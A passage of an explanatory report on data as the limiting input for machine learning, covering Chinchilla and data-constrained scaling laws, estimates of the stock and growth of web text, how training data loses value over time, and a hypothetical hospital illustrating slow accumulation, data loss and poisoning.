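# Data as the limiting input for machine learning: slow accumulation, loss and poisoning

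## What does it mean for data to be the limiting input?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The program that learns, called the model, is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Big language models have billions of them. Training sets the parameters through many small adjustments. The model makes a prediction from an example, and an algorithm works out which way to move each parameter to improve that prediction slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in those directions and repeats the process with the next example.

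For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, a unit that averages about three quarters of an English word. Developers judge the model by its loss, which is its average prediction error on data outside its training set, so a lower loss is better. The loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averaging over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

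The loss a model reaches depends on compute (the number of arithmetic operations available to the developer), algorithms (the design of the model and of the procedure that adjusts it) and data. An input is limiting when increasing it would improve the model most, while increasing the others would help little. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, argue that data are now the limiting input in language modelling, because compute has grown faster than the supply of high-quality text, and that the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and languages with little written material. Data can also be limiting outside language. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point to models that imitate physical simulations, where each training example requires running a computationally intensive equation solver, and to medical imaging,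 where experts have to label the scans.

### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. Many current ones descend from a 2022 formula that takes its name from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built to test it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with

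L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor: text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would often miss the next token. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from a model too small to represent every pattern in the language. B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss that comes from training on too few tokens. Both terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow, at speeds that the exponents α and β set.

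Hoffmann and colleagues derived this form by splitting a model's error into the error of an ideal predictor, the additional error of the best possible model with N parameters, and the error that remains because training takes a finite number of steps over a finite sample. Theory for simpler settings suggests exponents of about one half. The fitted exponents were lower, at α = 0.34 for parameters and β = 0.28 for data. The fit also gave E = 1.69 for the ideal predictor's error, and coefficients of A = 406.4 for the parameter term and B = 410.7 for the data term.

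The data exponent β is not known precisely to two decimal places. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper, refitted the formula to 240 of them and got β = 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. They traced the discrepancy partly to the rounding of the printed constants and partly to a fitting program that stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. A value of 0.3 falls between the two estimates and is close enough for arithmetic.

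With β = 0.3, doubling the data cuts the data term by about 19%, since 2^−0.3 ≈ 0.81. To halve the term, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. At β = 0.28 the factor is about twelve, and at β = 0.37 it is between six and seven. Reducing the term to a quarter at β = 0.3 takes about a hundred times the original data.

### When the data term dominates

Since α and β are close, comparing the two terms shows whether doubling the data or the parameters would help more. The comparison below uses Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and the sizes and token counts that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists for three well-known models.

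| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term, A/N^α | Data term, B/D^β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the data term is more than twice the size term. The original 2022 constants make the gap wider still, at 0.25 against 0.05. The prevailing advice at the time came from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than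 four times as many tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Other researchers have since reproduced the scaling result, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Meta's Llama 3 8B is the opposite case, since it would gain a good deal from more parameters but little from more text. The figures in its row are extrapolated, because 15 trillion tokens is far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, but the direction is hardly in doubt. Such lopsided training can still make sense because, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out, the cost of running a model after training favours small models trained on a great deal of data.

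Gopher was short of data because of how DeepMind allocated its compute. More text existed, and DeepMind fixed the shortage by shifting compute from parameters to tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed budget forces a trade between the two. Data are limiting in a stricter sense when D cannot rise however much compute the developer has. As N then grows, the formula gives a loss that approaches E + B/D^β, because adding parameters does not reduce the data term.

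*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tests the strict case of a data limit, with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, raising the parameter count tenfold improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Too many passes over the same text also made the loss rise. The likely cause in both cases is overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. Better algorithms helped more than larger models did. The team pulled parameters toward zero much harder than usual during training and averaged the outputs of several models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the result, so how much a data shortage limits a model depends on the algorithms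 available.

The Chinchilla formula cannot reproduce the worsening that Kim and colleagues saw, because in it a larger N always lowers the loss. Bryant and Liu point out that the formula also counts repeated tokens the same as fresh ones, and that its predicted loss grows without bound as D shrinks. With the 2022 constants and D = 1, the predicted loss is above 400, whereas guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary gives a loss of 10.4. The best-known law of data dependence is therefore least reliable when data are very scarce, and later laws for repeated data are attempts to fix this.

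### Three hazards to one dataset

Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict how patients will fare in the year after an operation. It gains 20,000 complete records a year, so after five years it has 100,000. The hospital is invented and the exponent of 0.3 comes from web text, so the figures that follow are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The usual difficulty is that data arrives slowly. The hospital has a stock of 100,000 records and a flow of 20,000 new ones a year. At that rate, doubling the stock takes five years and cuts the data term by 19%. Halving the term takes about a million records in total, which the hospital would reach in about 45 years. Faster chips would not shorten either wait, because the hospital has to wait a year to record each one-year outcome.

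Data loss reduces the stock of data already collected. A ransomware attack or a botched move to a new records system can erase years of data in a day. A legal order to delete records, or patients' withdrawal of consent, also takes data out of use. Money can replace only part of what is lost, because the hospital can go on recording new patients but cannot repeat its observations of past ones, so those are gone unless a copy exists.

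Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns, and it can happen without shrinking the stock. Suppose someone with access to the database changes the recorded outcomes of 1,000 patients who received a certain implant, so that a model will rate the implant as safer than it is. The poison rate ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned, is 1%. The hospital still has 100,000 records, and the Chinchilla formula gives the same loss as before because D is the total number of records, including false ones.

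These hazards also make one another worse, because defending against poisoning can mean discarding good data, which is harder to replace when data arrives slowly. If the hospital learns that the tampering took place within one year's records, but cannot tell which entries are false, the cautious course is to discard the whole year. This removes the 1,000 bad records but also 19,000 sound ones. By the formula, the data term rises by about 7%, and the hospital needs a year to collect as many records again. A developer with a fast flow of data could discard the same number with little hesitation, since it could soon replace them.

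### Three senses of "predictable training"

People who call training predictable usually mean that they can forecast the quality of a run before starting it. Marin, an open project that builds language models, recorded a forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card of *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a smaller model in the series, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law fitted to small particle-physics models predicted the losses of five larger ones, which used up to 113 times the compute, with a maximum error of 0.66%.

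A few accurate forecasts do not show that small runs are enough to predict large ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took sets of training runs from four earlier studies, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, the fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. These factors look so much larger than Marin's 0.2% error partly because they measure differences in compute rather than loss. Loss falls so slowly at large scale that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, 14 times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 3%. But 3% is still many times Marin's reported error, so some of the ambiguity is real. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that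 any uncertainty in the exponent widens the range of the forecast as the target moves further from the pilot runs.

All of these forecasts take D as given. When enough data will exist is a separate question, which depends on how fast new data accumulates. Web text grows slowly compared with compute (Kim and colleagues cite 3% a year against a fourfold increase). Either forecast can be made without the other. A hospital with steady admissions can predict the year in which it will hold 200,000 records, yet have little idea how good the resulting model will be, because nobody has fitted a scaling law to records like its own. A language-model developer that already has more text than it needs can forecast the loss closely without having to predict when enough data will exist.

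"Predictable" can also mean that repeated runs give similar results. A random seed sets the parameters' starting values and often the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds yield different models. When data is plentiful, the differences in loss are tiny. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports that loss differed by about 0.03% to 0.06% across three repeats of the same trillion-token run, for each of two models, though three repeats may understate the true range. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty runs of small language models, also reports highly consistent training, with a few outliers.

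However, models with similar loss can differ in ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, across eight random seeds. Their accuracy on several standard tests varied greatly, even when the data was in the same order, while a measure derived from the loss stayed fairly stable.

The spread matters most for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, which is how a hospital would probably use its records. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for five seeds on a range of language tasks. The variance in accuracy was 12.83 on COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, and 0.07 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper attributes the lower variance on tasks like QQP to features such as larger datasets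 or simpler decision boundaries. Separating those two explanations would require repeated runs on one task with different numbers of examples, rather than a comparison of different tasks.

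## How fast does training data accumulate, and how fast does it go out of date?

Language models learn mostly from text that people have put on the public web. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the usable stock of such text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also estimated when a single training run would use the whole stock, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032.

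### Counting the public web

The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much text is in Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training datasets. At about four bytes per token, these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

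Much of that text is of little use for training. From other researchers' filtering experiments, the team concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without significantly harming the model. They then multiplied the remainder by roughly three to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion therefore includes repeated tokens. Taking 20% of 510 trillion leaves only about 100 trillion, and repetition accounts for the rest.

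In 2022, Epoch AI's first forecast wrongly predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that repeating text in training does little harm raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimated stock grew by a factor of about 30 without requiring any new text, and a new technique could change the estimate again.

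The date when developers will have used the whole stock of text is less uncertain than the size of the stock, because demand has grown so fast. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date by only 2.6 years, and finding twice as much text would delay it by less than ten months. Closed social platforms and messaging apps may each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of this text would delay the date by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use it at scale, for legal and privacy reasons.

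Epoch AI's median estimate is that developers will use all the available data in 2028. A rough calculation supports this date, since a training set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growing 2.4-fold a year, would reach about 330 trillion in 2028. The estimate assumes that developers follow the ratio of tokens to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Many instead train a smaller model on more tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. Epoch AI calculated that training on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter would bring the date forward to 2027, and that a hundred times the number would bring it forward to 2025.

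Published figures since then fit the trend, but they are weak evidence for it. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. That is 2.4 times what Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier, but only about a tenth of Epoch AI's effective stock, well short of the 2025 scenario. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives a median dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens for notable models in 2025, 2.11 times the median for 2024. (It labels these figures as arithmetic operations, but they only make sense as tokens.) The same series jumped 91-fold the year before, so a single year's growth in it is a poor guide to the trend. Developers of some of the largest models do not disclose their dataset sizes, so one of them could exhaust the public stock without outsiders noticing.

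### Supply against demand

Kim and colleagues give annual growth rates of 1.03-fold for web text and fourfold for pre-training compute. At those rates, text grows by a factor of 1.16 over five years and compute by a factor of about 1,000.

The comparison exaggerates the pressure on data, however. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the need for tokens grows only with the square root of compute, because the model grows along with the data. If compute quadruples each year, the need for data doubles each year and grows by a factor of 32 over five years. That is still about 28 times the growth in supply.

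The 3% figure for web text is also uncertain. Google's index seems to have stayed roughly the same size for a decade, so new pages must have replaced the 2% to 16% that vanish each year. The number of internet users and the amount of text on an average page each grow by 2% to 4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 0% to 10% for the annual growth of web text. Even at 10%, text would grow only 1.6-fold in five years, so the choice of rate hardly affects the conclusion.

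Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, processed 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024 and obtained 100 to 500 billion tokens of filtered English text from each, or 29 trillion in total. They removed duplicates only within each release, so a page crawled in ten different months could count ten times. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the 2024 and 2025 releases it used had never appeared in an earlier one. If those pages are of average length, the archive gains somewhat less than a trillion tokens of newly found English text a year, compared with the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data.

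Text that is new to a dataset may have been written long before. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, note that the number of sites in three widely used datasets doubled or tripled in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. Some of the added text is also AI-generated. In the two datasets that extend past 2022, the share of text that a detector attributed to AI was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. Detectors make mistakes, but the frequency of stock phrases typical of chatbots rose in the same way.

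Paying people to write could make text accumulate faster, but it would be expensive. In an example from Villalobos and colleagues, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. The calculation assumes that they type every day without pausing to think, so useful text would cost more.

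### Where nature or people set the pace

Web text is a by-product of what billions of people do anyway, but in many other fields data accumulates only as fast as the process that produces it. When data arrives at a constant rate, the number of years a dataset takes to double is its current size divided by the amount added each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Weather is the clearest example. Satellites have observed the whole globe in detail since about 1979, and Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a forecasting model it published in 2023, on 39 years of records starting from that date. A 40-year record takes 40 more years to double. Spending more on airborne sensors or on digitising old ships' logbooks adds detail and recovers part of the past, but it doesn't make new years of weather accumulate faster. The number of years matters because some events are rare.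 An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 45% chance of being absent from a 40-year record, however many measurements the record contains, and a 20% chance of being absent from an 80-year record.

Funding more laboratories could speed up the collection of protein structures, though many of the proteins whose structures are still unknown are hard to purify or crystallise. Laboratories have deposited roughly 250,000 experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971, and they add around 15,000 a year. At that rate, the archive would take about 17 years to double in size. Its American operators have put the average cost of determining a structure at about $100,000, so another 250,000 would cost some $25 billion.

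More money can add patients to a study, but it can't shorten the wait for their clinical outcomes. UK Biobank, a long-running health study, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and this first phase cost about £62 million, or £124 a person. Nobody could know a ten-year outcome for any of them before 2016. With a larger budget, the study would have enrolled more people in the same years, but their ten-year outcomes would have come no earlier. If the invented hospital pooled its records with those of nine similar hospitals, it would have ten times as many new records each year but would wait just as long for each outcome.

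Robot demonstrations are the easiest of these to speed up. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the movements. Each recording takes as long as the task, but any number of people can make them at once. About 50 people spent a year collecting DROID, an academic dataset released in 2024 that contains 76,000 demonstrations totaling 350 hours. In late 2025 the robotics company Generalist claimed to hold 270,000 hours of object-handling data and to be adding 10,000 hours a week. If so, it collects as much every six hours as the DROID team did in a year. At an assumed $50 an hour for operator and equipment, collecting data at that rate would cost $26 million a year, which a well-funded company can afford but most university groups cannot.

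### Measuring how data ages

A growing stock of data helps less if the older data is losing value. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measure this decline using what they call equivalent size. They train a model on old data, measure its loss on current data, and work out how much current data the same kind of model would need to reach the same loss. If 100 MB of old text does as well as 80 MB of current text, its equivalent size is 80 MB and its effectiveness is 80%.

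Their experiment used posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2006 and 2018. The team divided the text into periods of several years at the start, when the site was small, and into single months from 2012. For each period, they trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters, on training sets that doubled in size from 1.25 million to 40 million words. This let them fit a curve relating loss to the amount of data. They then tested every model on text from every other period and used the curves to convert the losses into equivalent amounts of data.

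After about seven years, 100 MB of text was worth about 50 MB of current text. The measurement is least reliable for recent data. An error of 0.1 in the loss shifts the equivalent size by about 5 MB when the loss is about 5, but by about 50 MB when the loss is about 4, as it is for fresher text. For some models, the estimated equivalent size was even larger than the 100 MB they were trained on.

How quickly data goes out of date depends heavily on the subject. A companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), repeated the measurement for separate Reddit forums and fitted an exponential decline to each. Text lost half its value in 8.2 years for Reddit as a whole, 2.8 years for ice hockey, 3.0 for world news, 4.6 for politics and 67 for relationships. The figure for history was more than 100 years, far longer than the period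 the data cover, so it shows only that the team saw almost no decline.

A smooth curve can hide sudden changes. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015 and reached its lowest point in February 2016, during the American presidential primaries. Measurements up to 2014 would have given a developer little warning. The paper's explanations for why text from some forums ages faster are also rather loose. It attributes the faster ageing of basketball talk, compared with American football, to the larger number of games in a season. Baseball has more games than either, but baseball talk ages more slowly than basketball talk, which the paper attributes to players' longer careers.

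Some of the non-text data that takes longest to collect also stays useful longest. A correct protein structure from 1990 still describes the same protein. Weather records go out of date slowly as the climate changes, clinical records go out of date when treatments change, and robot demonstrations may become less useful when a laboratory changes its robots.

### Why no single discount rate works

Valavi and colleagues prove that even an unlimited amount of old data can be worth only a finite amount of current data. Suppose that current text follows a probability distribution P and old text a slightly different one, Q. A perfect learner with unlimited old text would learn Q exactly. Its average loss on current text would be

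H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the unpredictability of current text, like the floor E in the Chinchilla law. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the text follows P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and more old text does not reduce it. A model trained on current text avoids this extra loss, so its loss falls toward H(P) as its data grows. At some finite amount of data, its loss matches that of the model trained on unlimited old text.

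This rules out the usual way of depreciating an asset, which multiplies its value by a fixed fraction for each year of age. A fixed fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited, but under the theorem the value is finite. The discount must therefore depend on the dataset's size as well as its age, and Valavi and colleagues show, under some further assumptions, that a larger dataset loses a larger share of its value. They contrast data with a juice maker's stored apples, which give less juice as they dry out but can still fill any number of boxes if there are enough of them.

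A simplified calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that old text teaches a model as quickly as current text does, but adds a constant penalty K to the loss. The equivalent size m of n megabytes of old text then satisfies

B/m^β = B/n^β + K

With β = 0.3 and K chosen so that 100 MB of seven-year-old text is worth 50 MB, the formula gives the following values.

| Seven-year-old text | Worth in current text | Share of original size |
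|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | 50 MB | 50% |
| 1 GB | about 280 MB | 28% |
| 10 GB | about 1.1 GB | 11% |
| Unlimited | about 13 GB | approaches 0% |

Only the first row comes from a measurement, and the last is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.37 it would be about 3 GB. The trend still matters when applying the seven-year figure to a modern language model, because the Reddit models learned from 100 MB, or roughly 25 million tokens, and developers now use trillions. On size alone, old text should lose a larger share of its value in a modern dataset. General web text may drift more slowly than Reddit conversation, though, which would make that loss smaller.

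### Later evidence from larger models

The closest recent experiment is by Thomas and colleagues, who trained models with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens each, using text from a single year between 2013 and 2025 for each model. They tested each model on the other years and subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the two years in all three datasets. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. Developers always face this harder case, because people use a model after its training data has been collected. The result confirms that web text goes out of date, but because Thomas and colleagues reported excess loss rather than equivalent size, it doesn't give a half-life to compare with Reddit's.

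They also tested whether developers should leave old text out. Models trained on only the most recent five years usually predicted the following year's web pages and medical abstracts better than models trained on all years. For scientific papers on arXiv, a preprint server, they had no clear advantage. The researchers advise sampling old text less often rather than discarding it. All of these models had the same training budget, and five years of web text was far more than that budget required, so the models trained only on recent web text saw just as much text as the others. A hospital that discarded its older records, by contrast, would have less data to train on.

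Another test in the same paper is closer to the hospital's problem, because it fixes the number of examples that experts can label. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to identify the type of weakness behind a reported software vulnerability. Using examples from only the latest year, instead of from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the next year's reports by an average of 2.63 percentage points. So if a developer can label only a limited number of examples, it seems better to choose recent ones, at least in a field that changes as quickly as computer security.

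Old data can hurt a model's performance in one subject and improve it in another. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters month by month on the Common Crawl releases, with or without older text mixed into each update. Including older text worsened results on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and on documentation for PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly. It improved results on mathematics and on NumPy, a more stable library. On general web text, models updated only on new data forgot much of the old. With the right mixture, updating nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years and needed 2.6 times less compute.

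More compute does not seem to solve the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models still do worse on text from after their training period, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of nineteenth-century Polish. Luu and colleagues found a year later that further training recovers only part of the lost performance. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which concerns questions about changing laws, cites tests by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on material from after their release. Valavi and colleagues' theory suggests that larger training sets would lead to faster decline, but these tests support it only weakly because newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways.

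Some apparent ageing may come from gaps in the training data. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that every model's accuracy began to fall faster for events after about September 2021. The paper suggests that training datasets contain less text about recent periods than about earlier ones, perhaps partly because more websites now block crawlers. If so, the remedy would be to add more text about recent periods, and the rate of decline would be a poor measure of how fast the language or the world was changing.

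### When the useful stock stops growing

Accumulation and ageing together put a ceiling on what a constant flow can achieve. Suppose that data arrives at a steady rate of F items a year and loses half its value every h years. After t years, the useful stock, counted in equivalent current items, is

F × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

With a half-life of seven years, h / ln 2 is about 10.1, so the useful stock levels off at about ten years of flow. It reaches half of that level after seven years and 86% after twenty. From then on, new data mostly replaces the value that old data loses.

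The hospital's 100,000 records from the past five years would be worth about 79,000 current ones. At 20,000 new records a year, its stock would never be worth more than about 202,000 current records, and reaching that ceiling would cut the data term by about a quarter. Waiting would therefore never halve the term, whereas it would do so in 45 years if records did not age. To halve it, the hospital would have to roughly quadruple its intake, for instance by pooling records with similar hospitals.

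Long follow-up worsens the problem because the records are already old when they are complete. If a record starts losing value on the day of the operation, a ten-year outcome would be worth only 37% as much as a current one when the hospital could first use it.

The half-life used here comes from Reddit, and medicine may change more slowly or more quickly. With the hockey forum's half-life of 2.8 years, the ceiling would be about four years of flow, and with the relationships forum's 67 years it would be about 96. The calculation also assumes that every dataset has the same half-life and that the values of different years are independent. Neither assumption is exact, according to Valavi and colleagues' argument. Larger datasets lose a larger share of their value, so the value of a very large stock would probably level off sooner than the formula predicts.

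Valavi and colleagues conclude that a company's stock of data matters most while the company is small, and that the flow of new data becomes more important as it grows. A competitor with enough recent data can match a rival that has been collecting for decades. They also show that deleting the oldest data can improve a model when the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in quantity, although giving old data less weight is usually better. The right weights depend on the size of the dataset, so a company has to recalculate them as its dataset grows.

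## How well can training be predicted when data are scarce?

A developer who has run out of new data can train for more than one epoch, which is a full pass over the unique data. Most large language models of the early 2020s trained for a single epoch, and the Chinchilla law assumes this. Its formula treats repeated tokens as new, so it overestimates how much the model learns from later epochs and leaves out the overfitting that eventually makes the loss rise.

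### Counting repeated data as less data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tried to measure how much repeated tokens contribute to training. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on web text, for up to 1,500 epochs. They kept the form of the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of tokens with "effective data", D′, the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect.

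They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives, to a close approximation,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra epochs after the first. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the fit gave 15.39. Four epochs means three extra ones, so

D′/U = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 3.73

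Training for four epochs on one dataset is therefore about as effective as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh data. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

D′ cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16.4 datasets, however many epochs the developer adds. With β = 0.3, repeating the data can therefore cut the data term by at most 57% compared with a single epoch. If the formula held for patient records, the invented hospital could halve the data term by training for about 15 epochs. Collecting enough new records to do the same would take 45 years. But the hospital can gain from repetition only once, and any sensible training run would already use it, so further improvement still depends on new patients.

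The ceiling is much less certain than the value of a few repeats, because R* depends heavily on whether the fit also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues included this discount. Lovelace and colleagues later estimated R* without it, both for their own models and for many of the 2023 runs.

| Fit | R* | Value of four epochs, in datasets | Ceiling, in datasets |
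|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, published fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 16.4 |
| Same runs, without the discount on parameters | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, own runs | 7.8 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, refit of 2023 runs | 23.8 | 3.8 | 24.8 |

All four fits put the value of four epochs at roughly three to four datasets, but their ceilings differ by a factor of six.

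The formula also assumes that extra epochs can stop helping but never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was wrong. Some of their models did get worse, and they removed the clear cases from the fit as outliers. For models whose loss rose midway through training, such as some trained for 44 epochs, the formula's predicted loss was much too low.

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

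Lovelace and colleagues made the harm explicit. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual losses were higher than these predictions, and the gap was larger for more epochs, larger models and smaller datasets. In its simplest form, their law adds one term for this gap:

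L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × (N/U)

Repeated tokens reduce the data term as much as new tokens do, but each extra epoch adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how strongly a training recipe overfits, and was 0.023 for the standard recipe.

The table applies the law to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. P depends on the other constants in the fit, so the table uses the values that Lovelace and colleagues found, including a data exponent of 0.43 instead of the usual 0.3.

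| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Training for about eight epochs works best, and sixteen are no better than four. If the model had twice as many parameters, the best number of epochs would fall to about five.

On the runs with repeated data, the simple law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A more flexible version explained 99%. Its penalty is P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, and the fit gave δ = 1.68, so each extra epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. The effective-data formula also did worse on the 2023 runs, which Lovelace and colleagues had not used to design their law.

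A harder test is whether a law can be used to choose a good training plan in advance. Lovelace and colleagues limited training to 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. For each of the three laws, they found the model size and number of epochs with the lowest predicted loss, then trained a model with those settings. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

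| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Penalty, flexible version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The first and last rows differ by about 0.14 in loss. The new law also did better than Chinchilla's at two smaller budgets, though at one of them its perplexity was only 0.47 lower. The 500-million-token result is impressive because the 2.2-billion-parameter model was far outside the range of the fit. The single-epoch runs went up to 1 billion parameters, but the multi-epoch runs, which determine the penalty, went up to only 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens.

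### Why the advice changed

By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with limited data in 2023 to train smaller models for more epochs than Chinchilla recommends. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for single-epoch training. Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated these from Hoffmann and colleagues' models, which were trained on the same web dataset but with different software and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%.

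The borrowed constants gave a poor baseline, so the fitted formula made extra parameters lose value quickly and small models look better. When Lovelace and colleagues used the corrected constants, this discount nearly vanished, and the same formula favoured larger models trained for fewer epochs.

This explains the difference between the formulas, but not the result of a direct test in the 2023 paper, in which a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla recommends reached a lower loss with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. That test used 465 times as much compute as the perplexity comparison above. Its model also had only about one parameter for every three or four unique tokens, whereas the 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters per unique token. The best plan may depend on this ratio. Testing this would require training models according to both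 laws' plans at the larger scale.

### Spending compute to save data

These laws describe a particular training recipe, and a better recipe can change their constants. One way to improve the recipe is regularisation, which covers methods that discourage overfitting. In weight decay, a common form of regularisation, the training algorithm shrinks each parameter by a small fraction of its value at every step, so a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it in the same direction.

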